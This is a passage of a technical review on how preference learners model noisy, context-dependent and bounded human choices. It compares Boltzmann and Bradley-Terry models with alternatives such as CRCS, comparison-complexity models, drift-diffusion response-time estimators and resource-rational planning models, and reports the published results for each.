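Adding a duplicate of an option draws choices away from the original, but adding a new option can also make a similar one more popular. In *Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities with a Human-like Model*, De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues (2024) imagine a choice between trips to Paris and London, both with free coffee. Paris gets 70% of the choices and London 30%. When a travel agent adds a London trip without the coffee, the share of London with coffee rises to 40%.

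The Boltzmann formula cannot produce this increase with any rewards or β, because a new option only adds to the denominator and so lowers the probability of everything already on the menu. LESS does even worse. If the two London trips count as near-identical, LESS halves the weight of London with coffee and cuts its share to 18% or less.

Psychologists call this the attraction effect and the useless trip a decoy. It is one of several context effects, in which the rest of the menu changes how people choose between two options. In the compromise effect, a mid-priced hotel gains customers when a luxury hotel is added to the list, because the mid-priced one is now the middle option. In the similarity effect, a new option takes most of its share from the option it resembles, as the blue bus did.

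People may have stable preferences to learn despite these effects. In 2016, Andrew Howes and colleagues proposed a model of the effects in which people have fixed utilities but can only estimate them. A person makes a noisy calculation of each option's overall utility, and also compares the options attribute by attribute, noticing which is cheaper or has better reviews. They then pick the option with the highest expected utility given all this evidence.

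In this model, it makes sense for a decoy to raise the appeal of the option that beats it. Suppose each option's utility is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. An option's expected utility is then 1/2, but it rises to 2/3 if the option is known to beat one other. London with coffee gets this kind of boost because it clearly beats London without coffee, while Paris doesn't clearly beat either.

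Inferring preferences from choices is hard with this model, because the learner never observes the person's noisy impressions and has to average over all of them. De Peuter and colleagues' method, CRCS, trains one neural network to estimate the expected utilities a person would arrive at, and another to predict the resulting choices. Another version, LC-CRCS, also lets the average attributes of the options on the menu change how much each attribute matters. This idea comes from an earlier model, the linear context logit (LCL), which learns context effects from data without a theory of what causes them.

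The models were compared on four sets of real choices. Each model's score is its negative log-likelihood on choices held back from training, and lower is better.

| What people chose between | Boltzmann | LCL | CRCS | LC-CRCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three hotels | 573 | 553 | 536 | 536 |
| Two voting districts (which is more compact?) | 3,432 | 3,305 | 3,371 | 3,276 |
| Six hypothetical cars | 7,414 | 7,290 | 7,322 | 7,345 |
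| Three rental properties | 103,669 | 100,683 | 100,450 | 99,147 |

The best model in each row improves on the Boltzmann score by only about 2% to 6%, and the simpler LCL did better for cars.

The difference in the inferred values was much larger. For the voting districts, De Peuter and colleagues compared the order given by the utilities inferred from the pairwise choices with separate groups' rankings of six larger sets of districts, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The Boltzmann model scored 0.16, LCL 0.29, LC-CRCS 0.53 and CRCS 0.62. LC-CRCS predicted the choices best but did no better than CRCS at recovering the rankings, so selecting a model by its predictions may not yield the one that recovers values best.

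Participants saw only two districts at a time, so there was no third option to act as a decoy. The gain presumably comes from modelling how people compare attributes one by one. The researchers also helped CRCS by building prior knowledge about its noise parameters into the fit, and they found that some constraint of this kind was essential for matching the rankings.

A model with the context effects built in needs less human data. In a replay of the rental property choices, the learner chose up to 25 questions for each of 75 people. After only one question, both versions of CRCS predicted the remaining answers better than the other models did. LCL did much worse because it had to learn the context effects from scratch.

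Both networks need training on many example menus before they can be applied to real people, and De Peuter and colleagues suspect that a shortage of such menus explains the poor result for cars. A trained model also works for only one menu size and requires every option to be described as a list of attributes. A hotel can be described by its price and rating, but a chatbot's answer has no obvious list of attributes, and the model doesn't account for the effort of reading it.

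### Hard comparisons

Most RLHF data consists of choices between two answers, with no third option to act as a decoy or duplicate. But even for pairs, the Boltzmann formula makes the strong assumption that the chance of a mistake depends only on the difference in reward between the two answers.

Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, give an example with three phone plans. The first costs \$10.95 a month plus \$4.45 per gigabyte, the second \$11 plus \$3.45 per gigabyte, and the third \$32 plus \$1.60 per gigabyte. For someone who uses 11.35 gigabytes a month, the second and third plans both save about \$11.30 compared with the first, so the Boltzmann formula predicts the same error rate for both comparisons. But the second plan is easier to judge, because an extra five cents a month is clearly worth paying to save a dollar per gigabyte, while judging the third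 takes some arithmetic.

In their model, the probability of choosing option $x$ over option $y$ is

$$P(x \text{ over } y) = G\left(\frac{U(x) - U(y)}{\sum_k |w_k (x_k - y_k)|}\right)$$

Here $x_k$ is the value of attribute $k$, $w_k$ is how much the person cares about it, and $U(x) = \sum_k w_k x_k$ is total utility. The numerator is the net advantage of $x$. The denominator adds up the absolute differences on every attribute, so it is large when big advantages offset big disadvantages. $G$ is an increasing function that equals 1/2 at zero.

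The ratio is 1 when one option is at least as good as the other on every attribute. It is 0.99 for the easy phone comparison and 0.21 for the hard one. If $G$ is a straight line and people choose the worse option 2% of the time even when the other is better in every way, the error rate is about 2% for the easy comparison and 40% for the hard one.

A Boltzmann learner would interpret an easy comparison as a large difference in reward. Suppose a labeller compares two chatbot answers that are identical except for a typo, and picks the clean one 98% of the time. With β = 1, the learner infers that the typo lowers the reward by 3.9. If the same labeller picks a thorough answer over a concise one 60% of the time, the learner infers a gap of 0.4. The typo may matter far less to the labeller than the choice between thorough and concise, but it is much easier to judge.

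Shubatt and Yang tested their measure of comparison difficulty on large sets of choices between goods with several attributes, between lotteries, and between payments at different dates. People who faced the same question twice were 15 percentage points more likely to change their answer on the hardest comparisons than on the easiest. They also took longer and felt less sure on the hardest ones. Their model captured 70% of the predictable variation in choices between goods, and over 90% for lotteries and delayed payments.

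Multiplying every price by 1,000 leaves the ratio unchanged, so the formula oddly predicts that people make mistakes as often when choosing a house as when choosing a sandwich. Shubatt and Yang acknowledge that they leave out how people decide where to direct their mental effort, which models of limited attention try to capture.

Ordinary pairwise choices are enough to estimate both the weights and $G$, but the learner has to know which attributes people are trading off. *From Weights to Words* (2026), which predicts people's judgments about moral dilemmas, among other things, starts from the usual Bradley-Terry model and computes utility as a weighted sum of features from a language model. One could put those features into the denominator above, but they may not match what a person finds hard to weigh up.

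Changing the shape of the noise does not solve the problem. The probit model, which goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone in 1927, replaces Gumbel errors with normal ones:

$$P(a \text{ over } b) = \Phi\left(\frac{r(a) - r(b)}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right)$$

$\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\sigma$ is the spread of each error. According to *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* (2024), the probit and Bradley-Terry models are often the most accurate and easiest to use when options are close in value. But if $\sigma$ is the same for every pair, the chance of a mistaken choice still depends only on the difference in value between the two options.

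Probit models are more useful when they allow the errors of different options to be correlated. If the errors for the red and blue bus always move together, the car is still chosen half the time. But the model then needs a correlation for every pair of options, which means 45 for a menu of ten, and a computer has to approximate the choice probabilities.

### Forced choices

Some of the noise may come from how the question is posed, because a labeller who can't tell two answers apart but has to pick one will pick more or less at random. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) lists this limit of discernibility, along with conflicting utilities, among the reasons people depart from the standard of a single, precisely known utility.

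*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) compares a probit chooser with someone who may decline to choose when the utility gap between the options is smaller than σ. If σ = 1 and the true gap is 0.5, a forced choice is wrong 36% of the time under the probit formula, while the person who is free to say "I can't tell" makes no mistake.

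A person can also be unable to choose because they care about two things that conflict. In an example from Benavoli and colleagues, one option scores 9.1 and 8.9 on a person's two utilities and another scores 9.5 and 3.1, so neither is better on both. If forced to choose, the person may pick one today and the other tomorrow, which will look irrational under a model that assumes a single utility.

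That learner would conclude from an even split that the options are equally good. If they were, a small improvement to either should decide the choice. But raising the second option's scores to 9.6 and 3.2 doesn't decide it, because that option still scores far below the first on the second criterion.

The fix is to let people decline to choose and to fit several utilities at once. Benavoli and colleagues do this with Gaussian processes, which give a probability distribution over possible utility functions. From 100 simulated choices among 60 options, they recovered two utilities, up to order-preserving changes of scale. They have not shown that the method works with real labellers.

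Separating guesses from other answers also requires changing how the data is collected, because a dataset of forced choices doesn't record which answers were guesses. Christiano and colleagues let their contractors say that they couldn't compare two clips, but left those pairs out of the training data, so the reward model learned nothing from them.

### Errors that repeat

When a dataset pools many people, a 60–40 split could mean that each person picks the first option 60% of the time, or that 60% of people always pick it and the rest never do. The Boltzmann formula gives the same probability in both cases, but the two cases lead to very different predictions about what any one person will do next.

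Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, describe someone who can walk to work by several routes. Route B is the shortest, but the person takes route A for four days. If the learner knows the reward function, the Boltzmann model still predicts route B with high confidence on the fifth day, because it draws new noise independently at every step, so past choices don't affect its predictions. But people have habits, and someone who took route A yesterday will probably take it again.

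Their repair is to apply the exponential formula to whole policies:

$$p(\pi) \propto e^{\beta J(\pi)}$$

$J(\pi)$ is the total discounted reward a person can expect from following policy $\pi$. The person is more likely to draw a policy with a higher $J(\pi)$, but draws only once and keeps that policy. After each action it observes, the learner uses Bayes' rule to update its estimate of which policy the person is following.

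In a simplified example, everyone has a usual route and takes it 90% of the time, and someone who prefers B has an 88% chance of having made B their usual route. Before the first day, the probability that this person takes route A is 20%. It rises to 54% after one trip along A and to 90% after four. A model that draws new noise for each trip keeps the probability at 20%.

The difference matters even more when the learner doesn't know which route the person prefers. Suppose both preferences are equally likely at first, and someone who prefers A behaves as the mirror image of someone who prefers B. If the noise is fresh on each trip, four trips along A are independent pieces of evidence, and the odds that the person prefers A rise to 283 to 1. If people have habits, the odds are only about 7 to 1, and they never go much higher however long the learner watches. The extra trips show that the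 person has a habit but add almost no evidence about which route they prefer.

Laidlaw and Dragan tested prediction rather than reward inference, using recordings of people playing Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks make and deliver soup together. The models were given the game's reward function and predicted each player's next action. In all three kitchens tested, the Boltzmann model did no better than random guessing. The policy distribution did nearly as well as a neural network trained on recordings of other human games, though it adapted to each player using only the current game, which lasted about three minutes.

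Part of this gap comes from players standing still, which accounted for most of the recorded actions. When Laidlaw and Dragan left those actions out, the Boltzmann model improved but still did worse than the other two. They also tried a version with no information about rewards. It looked almost as good at first, mostly because it kept predicting that players would stand still, but it predicted other actions badly, so knowing the reward function did help.

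This fix takes a lot of computation because it requires a distribution over all policies, rather than the single policy the Boltzmann model needs. Laidlaw and Dragan approximate the distribution with a neural network that turns a list of 1,000 random numbers into a policy. They train it against a second network, a process they found prone to instability. They then sample 50,000 policies and train a third network on the resulting games. To infer rewards, a learner would have to repeat all of this for every candidate reward function or find a way to share computation between them.

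The policy distribution also can't predict the direction of a mistake in advance. It could learn from a particular student's behavior that they keep missing deadlines, but it wouldn't predict beforehand that students will be too optimistic.

Lindner and El-Assady (2022), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, argue that models of humans need to be personal, contextual and dynamic. An expert may be able to demonstrate a task almost perfectly, while a novice can only judge whether someone else did it well. A doctor may check an AI system's advice more carefully than someone using a phone assistant. People also get tired, lose interest, and learn how the system works.

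The policy distribution adapts to each player but doesn't allow for changes in a player's habits. Suppose the walker discovers on the fifth day that route B is shorter and switches for good. In the simplified version above, the learner needs to see three trips along B before it assigns about equal probability to a habit of taking A and a habit of taking B. A model that allowed for changes of habit would detect the switch sooner, but it would also give old observations less weight, so it would need more data to learn a habit in the first place.

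Lindner and El-Assady argue for better models of humans but don't supply one. Their paper offers 18 research questions and no experiments. They find neuroscience too detailed to be useful for this yet, and psychology often too broad. They concede that researchers use simple human models mainly because these make learning tractable, and that realistic models will probably make it harder.

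## What do response times add to choices?

Most preference learners ignore how long a person takes to choose between two options. People usually decide quickly when they much prefer one option, and slowly when they are torn. Response times could therefore help measure how strong a preference is, which a single choice can't show because it gives only the preference's direction.

*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an online shop that shows a customer one product at a time. The customer skips nearly everything, so the choices barely distinguish a product they hate from one they almost bought. But they probably took longer to skip the one they almost bought, so response times can help distinguish the two.

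### The drift-diffusion model

The drift-diffusion model (DDM) treats a decision as a build-up of noisy evidence. The psychologist Roger Ratcliff used it in a theory of memory in 1978, and it has since become a standard model of quick choices between two options.

Suppose someone is choosing between an apple and a banana. They first spend some time taking in what the options are, which psychologists call the non-decision time. Evidence then starts at zero and moves up or down from moment to moment. On average it moves at a rate μ, called the drift, which equals the reward of the apple minus the reward of the banana. Random noise pushes it around on the way. After deliberating for a time τ, the person has evidence

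$$E(\tau) = \mu\tau + B(\tau)$$

where $B(\tau)$ is Gaussian noise with mean 0 and variance τ. The person picks the apple if the evidence reaches an upper boundary at $+a$, and the banana if it reaches a lower boundary at $-a$. Wide boundaries describe a cautious person, who decides slowly but consistently.

With boundaries at ±1, the choice probability and the mean decision time (leaving out the non-decision time) are

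$$P(\text{apple}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2\mu}}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[T] = \frac{\tanh(\mu)}{\mu}$$

Here tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, and tanh(μ) is close to μ when μ is small and levels off at 1 when μ is large. If the options are equally good, the mean time is 1.

| Drift μ | Choices of the better option | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73.1% | 0.92 |
| 1 | 88.1% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.48 |
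| 3 | 99.8% | 0.33 |

The choice rates for drifts of 2 and 3 are hard to tell apart. In 100 choices, a person with a drift of 2 makes about two mistakes and a person with a drift of 3 probably makes none. But their mean decision times differ by 0.15, and 100 choices are enough to measure each mean to within about 0.03.

If a learner ignores response times, the DDM reduces to the Bradley-Terry model, with $\beta = 2$ for boundaries at $\pm 1$ and $\beta = 2a$ for boundaries at $\pm a$. So in the DDM, β measures how cautious a person is.

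### Recovering the size of a preference

To get the drift back, score each choice of the apple as +1 and each choice of the banana as −1. The mean score is $P - (1 - P)$, which works out to $\tanh(\mu)$. Dividing by the mean time gives

$$\frac{\tanh(\mu)}{\tanh(\mu)/\mu} = \mu$$

The mean score divided by the mean decision time is 0.964 / 0.482 = 2 for a drift of 2, and 0.995 / 0.332 = 3 for a drift of 3. Evidence grows at an average rate of μ, so its average at the time of the decision is μ times the mean decision time. Because evidence always ends at +1 or −1, that average is also the mean score. With boundaries at $\pm a$, the same division gives $\mu/a$.

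Response times therefore help separate β from the reward gap. Suppose Ann and Ben both pick the apple 88% of the time, but Ann has boundaries at ±2 and a reward gap of 0.5, while Ben has boundaries at ±1 and a gap of 1. Their choices look the same because the product $a\mu$ is 1 for both, but Ann takes 3.0 units of time on average and Ben takes 0.76. A learner can get $a\mu$ from the choices and $\mu/a$ from the ratio, then solve for each person's gap.

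This only works if Ann's evidence is as noisy as Ben's. Doubling a person's drift, boundaries and noise together changes neither their choices nor their response times. The DDM formulas avoid this ambiguity by assuming that everyone's noise is 1, which the data can't confirm.

### From repeated questions to large datasets

Li and colleagues describe each option by a list of features and assume that its reward is a weighted sum of them. For each pair of options, the learner adds up the signed choices and divides the sum by the total decision time. It then finds the weights by ordinary linear regression.

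They also work out how much each answer contributes to the estimate. With boundaries at ±1 and choices alone, an answer has a weight of 0.07 at a drift of 2 and 0.01 at a drift of 3. When the learner also uses response times, every answer has a weight at least as large as the shortest mean decision time among the questions, which is 0.33 if those are the only two questions. The theory is inconclusive for close calls, but in simulations response times added little and did no harm.

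Their main test was a linear bandit, a task in which the learner picks the questions and tries to identify the person's favourite option. The learner had a budget in seconds, so close calls used up more of it because people take longer to answer them. They fitted a DDM to each participant in three datasets of human choices and response times, including one of 42 people choosing between food gambles and one of 31 people judging snacks. They then used the fitted models to simulate answers to the learner's questions. The learner consistently picked the wrong favourite less often when it used response times. However, the simulated people followed the DDM exactly, so the test can't show whether real people follow it closely enough for the method to work.

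Averaging repeated answers to each question doesn't suit RLHF, where a dataset may contain each pair of chatbot answers only once. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, instead train one model to predict the mean decision time $t(X)$ for any pair $X$, and another to predict the reward gap $r(X)$. The obvious approach is to choose $r$ so that $r(X)\,t(X)$ matches the signed choice $Y$, but then any error in $t$ goes straight into $r$. Their loss adds a correction:

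$$\big(Y - (T - t(X))\,\tilde r(X) - r(X)\,t(X)\big)^2$$

$T$ is the observed decision time and $\tilde r$ is a rough first estimate of the reward gap, which can come from choices alone. Suppose the true gap is 2 and the learner overestimates the mean time by 10%. The obvious approach gives a gap of 1.82. With the correction and a first estimate that is 10% too low, the estimated gap is 1.98. The remaining error is about 1% because the two 10% errors multiply.

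Sawarni and colleagues prove that for linear rewards, the error when learning from choices alone grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, because people with strong preferences almost never make the mistakes that would reveal how strong those preferences are. Adding response times reduces this to polynomial growth. Their method also outperformed learning from choices alone on Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of about 500,000 generated images. The test used the dataset's images, but a DDM simulated every choice and response time, with an existing reward model in place of the humans.

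Echenique, Fallah and Jordan (2025), in *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data*, found a simpler loss. If $z$ is the signed choice, $t$ the decision time and $g$ the model's prediction for that pair, the learner minimises the average of

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,t\,g^2 - z\,g$$

For one answer, the minimum is at $g = z/t$. For repeated answers to the same question, it is at the total of the signed choices divided by the total time, which is the ratio from the previous section. The learner doesn't need a separate model of the mean time. The method also works for models other than the DDM, as long as they give a formula for the mean choice divided by the mean time.

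A learner that uses response times as well as choices was tested on real data from an experiment by Amasino and colleagues (2019), in which people chose between a smaller reward today and a larger one later. For each person, the learner trained on 100 choices and predicted 40 others, with an average error rate of 6%. It predicted choices better than a model trained without response times, and its estimates made people look more patient.

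Echenique and colleagues consider the more patient estimates more credible because the model predicts better. Better prediction is some evidence for the estimates, but it doesn't guarantee better inferred values, as the study of voting districts showed. They also report that 95% of the observed times fell within one standard deviation of the predicted mean. Under the DDM, only about 68% to 83% should, so the model probably overestimated how much the times vary.

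### Using only the order of the times

All of these methods need a formula that links response times to rewards. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) assumes only that, among comparable answers, faster ones tend to reflect stronger preferences. It sorts answers into groups, for example by labeller, and ranks each group from fastest to slowest.

Suppose a labeller picks an apple over a lemon in one second and a pear over a plum in three. The learner ranks the apple's win first and the pear's win second, and adds a dummy entry with a score of zero at the bottom. It then looks for rewards that make this ranking likely, treating the ranking as a series of Boltzmann choices from the entries that remain. If the reward gap is 2 for the apple and 1 for the pear, the ranking has probability

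$$\frac{e^2}{e^2 + e + 1} \times \frac{e}{e + 1} \approx 0.49$$

If the gaps are reversed, the probability is only 0.22. The Bradley-Terry model gives the two choices a probability of 0.64 in both cases, so it can't distinguish the stronger preference from the weaker one. When a group contains just one answer, ResponseRank reduces to Bradley-Terry, so answers without a recorded time can stay in the dataset.

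With simulated response times, ResponseRank matched the Bradley-Terry model using 61% to 83% of the data. The gain was smallest when a drift-diffusion model generated the times, because those times were the noisiest.

Kaufmann and colleagues also tried the method on MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared language-model answers. They compared response times only between choices made by the same labeller on texts of similar length. The response times were not a useful signal. The crowdworkers had also rated the strength of their preferences and written justifications, and the researchers suspect that the time this took obscured the time spent deciding. The method did help when they ranked comparisons by how many of the four labellers agreed instead of by response time, improving the score on a separate benchmark by 3 percentage points.

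### Averaging over people who disagree

RLHF datasets pool answers from many people, often anonymously. Suppose 70% of labellers prefer answer A with a drift of 1, and 30% prefer answer B with a drift of 3, all with boundaries at ±1. The average drift favours B by 0.2, but labellers choose A 62% of the time. Fitting a Bradley-Terry model to these choices would therefore favour A by 0.24.

Dividing the mean signed choice by the mean time makes this worse, giving 0.37 in favour of A. The ratio gives more weight to people who take longer to choose, and those are the people with mild preferences.

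Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, solve this by converting each response time into a weight before averaging. They derive a function $w(t)$ such that, whatever a person's drift, the signed choice multiplied by $w(t)$ equals that drift on average. With boundaries at ±1, an answer at time 0.2 gets a weight of 4, one at 0.5 a weight of 1, and one at 1 a weight of 0.16. Averaging the weighted choices over everyone then gives the average preference, even if each labeller answers only one question, anonymously.

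The function depends on the boundary, which the learner has to estimate. The learner uses the fastest answers to do this, because very fast answers become rarer as the boundaries widen.

On simulated data, the Bradley-Terry learner's error stopped shrinking as the dataset grew, while the new estimator's error kept falling. Echenique and colleagues also pooled real choices and response times from 98 participants in the experiment by Amasino and colleagues. They measured how closely the direction of the estimated preferences matched that of the participants' average preferences, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Because the participants' true preferences are unknown, that average was itself taken from estimates based on choices alone. With 5,000 answers, the new estimator scored about 0.998. The Bradley-Terry learner levelled off at 0.993 to 0.994, which is already within seven degrees of the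 average.

A learner can also try to adapt to new people instead of averaging over them. In *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) gave GPT-2, a small language model, a few choices from people it had not trained on and asked it to predict their other choices. On the real food gambles, adding response times raised its accuracy from 63% to 71% with 16 example choices, but by only about 2 percentage points with four. They also claim that adapting to new people from choices alone is impossible, but their proof covers only a simplified one-layer network.

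| Source | Tests with simulated times | Tests with real human times |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Fewer errors in finding a favourite; simulated people fitted to real ones | None |
| Sawarni and colleagues | Better reward estimates | None |
| Echenique and colleagues (2025) | – | Better predictions of choices over time |
| Kaufmann and colleagues | Same accuracy with 61–83% of the data | No benefit for language-model answers |
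| Echenique and colleagues (2026) | Error keeps falling with more data | Slightly better average preference |
| Sun and colleagues | Better predictions for new people | Better predictions for new people |

The successes with real times all come from short laboratory choices about food or money. The only test on language-model answers failed.

### What else makes people slow

Long answers take time to read. If reading adds the same amount to every response time, the resulting error is limited. Adding 0.5 to the times in the earlier example lowers the inferred drifts from 2 and 3 to 0.98 and 1.20, which shrinks the difference but preserves the order. In simulations by Li and colleagues, a learner that didn't subtract the non-decision time performed about as well as one that did.

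Reading time varies with the text, however, so a strong preference between two long essays could look like a weak one. ResponseRank can deal with this by comparing only answers of similar length. Echenique and colleagues (2026) show how to estimate a constant delay, and suggest handling length by adding it to the features that determine the drift. This suggestion seems doubtful, because an extra term in the drift pushes the person towards one option, whereas hard reading should slow them down whichever option they prefer.

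Shubatt and Yang found that a comparison can also be slow because it takes thought. If two phone plans save the same amount, a DDM learner would infer that the harder one to judge saves less. Choices alone already cause this mistake, and response times would make the learner more confident in it. Grouping by length helps only if length makes the comparison hard.

Distraction is another problem, especially with crowdworkers. If someone with a drift of 2 answers 20 questions and a phone call stretches one response time to 10 units, the mean time doubles and the inferred drift falls to about 1. Li and colleagues suggest tracking people's eyes to filter out such answers, but that would be hard for large datasets. Sawarni and colleagues cap long times for their theoretical guarantees. ResponseRank limits the effect because an interrupted answer falls to the bottom of its group whether the call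 lasted a minute or an hour.

The estimator for anonymous labellers gives very slow answers almost no weight, but careless fast ones can distort its estimate. With boundaries at ±1, an accidental click at time 0.05 counts as a preference of 19.

People also differ in how they trade speed for accuracy. Among the 42 people who chose between food gambles, the fitted boundary $a$ ranged from 0.715 to 2.467. When two options are equally good, the mean decision time is $a^2$, so the most cautious person would take about 12 times as long as the least cautious one, even if their preferences were the same. A learner can estimate the boundary separately for each person, or compare times only within a person's own answers. Either way, it has to know who gave each answer.

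An anonymous dataset doesn't contain that information. The 2026 estimator assumes that everyone has the same boundary, and Echenique and colleagues prove that when boundaries differ, their basic estimate converges to the lowest boundary in the population. They suggest estimating a boundary for each known group, such as people using the same interface. People within a group would still differ, as the 42 participants did even though they were all doing the same task.

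The basic DDM predicts that mistakes take as long as correct answers to the same question, but in some experiments people make mistakes faster. An extended DDM explains this by letting the evidence start at a random point instead of zero. If it starts near the wrong boundary, a mistake can happen quickly. Echenique and colleagues adapted their 2025 estimator to this version. But the proof behind the 2026 estimator requires a person's choice and response time to be independent once their drift and boundary are fixed. If mistakes are unusually fast, that estimator will treat them as strong preferences for the wrong option.

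## How can a learner model limited planning and attention?

Some comparisons take a lot of thought, and people often stop thinking before they have found the best option. This can be sensible. Resource rationality is the idea that people make the best use of limited computation, memory or attention. A resource-rational person picks the way of thinking $m$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[\,r \mid m\,] - \text{cost}(m)$$

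The first term is the expected reward of the choice that $m$ leads to, and the second is the time and effort $m$ takes, in the same units as the reward. Ortega and Braun's penalty for departing from habit is one possible second term.

Suppose someone knows that a noodle shop is worth 6 to them, while a new cafe is equally likely to be worth 2 or 8. Without further thought, the noodle shop is the better choice, since the cafe averages 5. If they read the cafe's reviews first, they get 8 half the time and 6 otherwise, which averages 7. Reading the reviews is therefore worthwhile only if the effort reduces that average by less than 1.

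Suppose the cafe is in fact worth 8. This person always goes to the cafe if reading the reviews lowers their utility by 0.5, and always to the noodle shop if it lowers their utility by 1.5. The Boltzmann formula with β = 1 gives the cafe 88% in both cases, because it leaves out the effort of working out what the options are worth. A Boltzmann learner that observes the person eating noodles every night will infer that they prefer noodles.

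*Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) gives a similar example in a maze. An agent prefers an orange star to a blue one, but heads for the blue star when the route to the orange one is harder to work out, even though that route is not longer than the other.

Evidence suggests that people economise on thinking in roughly this way. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, propose explaining human thinking as the best use of limited computation. Callaway, van Opheusden and colleagues (2022), in *Rational use of cognitive resources in human planning*, tracked what people considered by having them click to reveal the rewards along possible routes. People adapted their planning strategy to the task broadly as the resource-rational model predicts, but departed from it in some systematic ways. Ho, Abel and colleagues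 (2022), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, had people plan routes through mazes and then asked how aware they had been of each obstacle. People tended to notice the obstacles that mattered for the plan and overlook the rest.

### Searching, acting and replanning

Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, model people who plan a little, act, and then plan again. In place of a full reward function, the person has a goal, such as getting the blue gem in a maze of locked doors. They proceed as follows:

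1. They draw a search budget, which is the number of positions they will consider before they stop. With the settings used in the main tests, it averages 38.
2. They search outwards from where they are. Each position has a score $f$, which adds the cost of getting there to a rough guess of the remaining distance. They explore a position next with probability proportional to $e^{-f/\gamma}$, where γ sets how random the search is.
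3. When the budget runs out, they follow the path to the last position they selected.
4. At the end of that path, or if something unexpected happens, they draw a new budget and search again.

The exponential in step 2 is the Boltzmann formula, but here it adds noise to the search rather than to the actions. Once people have a partial plan, they carry it out exactly.

A failed plan can therefore reveal the agent's goal. In one maze, an agent uses its only key on a door that brings it closer to the blue gem, and then can't open the next door. It should have collected two other keys first. A perfect planner seeking the blue gem wouldn't make this mistake, but a planner with a small search budget might. The learner rules out the red gem as the goal when the agent walks past that gem's door, and settles on the blue gem when the agent unlocks the wrong door.

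To infer a goal from observed moves, the learner keeps a set of guesses, each with a goal and a partial plan. It drops guesses that fail to predict the next move and copies those that succeed. It extends a plan only when it runs out, so it never has to solve the whole maze for every goal in advance. In the gem maze, the search model took 3 seconds to start up, compared with 55 minutes for standard Bayesian IRL.

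Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared the two methods on four tasks. Standard Bayesian IRL often ran out of computation before it had a usable policy, and in two of the tasks it did no better than guessing. They therefore added an "oracle" version, which is given the paths in advance and concentrates its computation on them. The table shows how often each method ranked the true goal first after one quarter and after three quarters of the path.

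| Task | Search model, 1/4 | Boltzmann oracle, 1/4 | Search model, 3/4 | Boltzmann oracle, 3/4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving a taxi (3 goals) | 53% | 42% | 67% | 86% |
| Keys and gems (3 goals) | 74% | 44% | 74% | 80% |
| Spelling words with blocks (5 goals) | 78% | 73% | 91% | 96% |
| Attacking computer servers (20 goals) | 65% | 94% | 87% | 100% |

The search model usually did better early on, but the oracle always did better later. Although the oracle could not work in practice, this result suggests that much of the search model's advantage over standard Bayesian IRL comes from saving computation rather than from describing people better. The paths were also simulated, some by an optimal planner and the rest by the search model itself.

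There is less evidence from people. Eight people watched ten paths and judged which gem the agent wanted. Their average judgments correlated at 0.89 with the search model's and at 0.51 with the Boltzmann oracle's. This shows that the model resembles how people interpret others, which may differ from how they plan. Five people produced paths themselves. Three quarters of the way through these paths, the search model ranked the true goal first 79% of the time in the gem maze and 73% of the time with the blocks. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give no Boltzmann figure for these paths.

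The learner also needs a roughly correct model of how people search. In the block task, accuracy fell from 87% to 43% when simulated people used a cruder estimate of the remaining distance than the learner assumed. Part of that drop may have occurred because their behaviour was more random and so harder to interpret.

*Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) models two kinds of mistake besides those caused by limited planning. People can confuse their goal with a similar one, and they can carry out a good plan badly.

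### Estimating how much each person thinks

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues set the distribution of search budgets by hand. Jacob and colleagues estimate it from behaviour, separately for each person or group. If $p_i(b)$ is the probability that person $i$ uses budget $b$, and $\pi_b$ is the policy that a search with this budget produces, then

$$P(a \mid s) = \sum_b p_i(b)\, \pi_b(a \mid s, r)$$

The learner looks for the reward function $r$ and the budget distributions that together make the observed actions most probable.

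The learner has to work out what the person would do under every possible computational budget, which could take a long time. Jacob and colleagues avoid most of the extra time by using search methods that can stop at any point and still return an answer. A search 20 steps deep passes through depths 1 to 19 on the way, so computing all 20 policies takes about as long as computing the last.

The learner needs data from problems of varying difficulty to separate planning budgets from rewards. Suppose someone nearly always goes to the orange star in easy mazes, but goes to the blue one in 70% of hard mazes. Their choices in the easy mazes show that they prefer orange, and their choices in the hard ones suggest that they stop searching too soon about 70% of the time. If the learner had data only from hard mazes, a preference for blue would explain the choices equally well.

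In a test with simulated agents that searched to depths of 1 to 20, the model recovered the depths almost perfectly. It predicted 44% of the agents' moves, compared with 20% for a Boltzmann model. The comparison is hard to interpret, because guessing one of the four directions at random would be right 25% of the time. Jacob and colleagues suggest that the remaining errors come entirely from the inferred rewards, which are what a preference learner needs.

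They also used records of 948 games in which one person describes a colour and another has to pick it out of three. The budget is the number of steps of reasoning about how the other player will interpret a word. With players grouped by skill, their model identified the intended colour 84.0% of the time and the Boltzmann model 83.9%. With rounds of the game grouped by difficulty, their model did worse than the Boltzmann model, at 82.7% against 83.5%.

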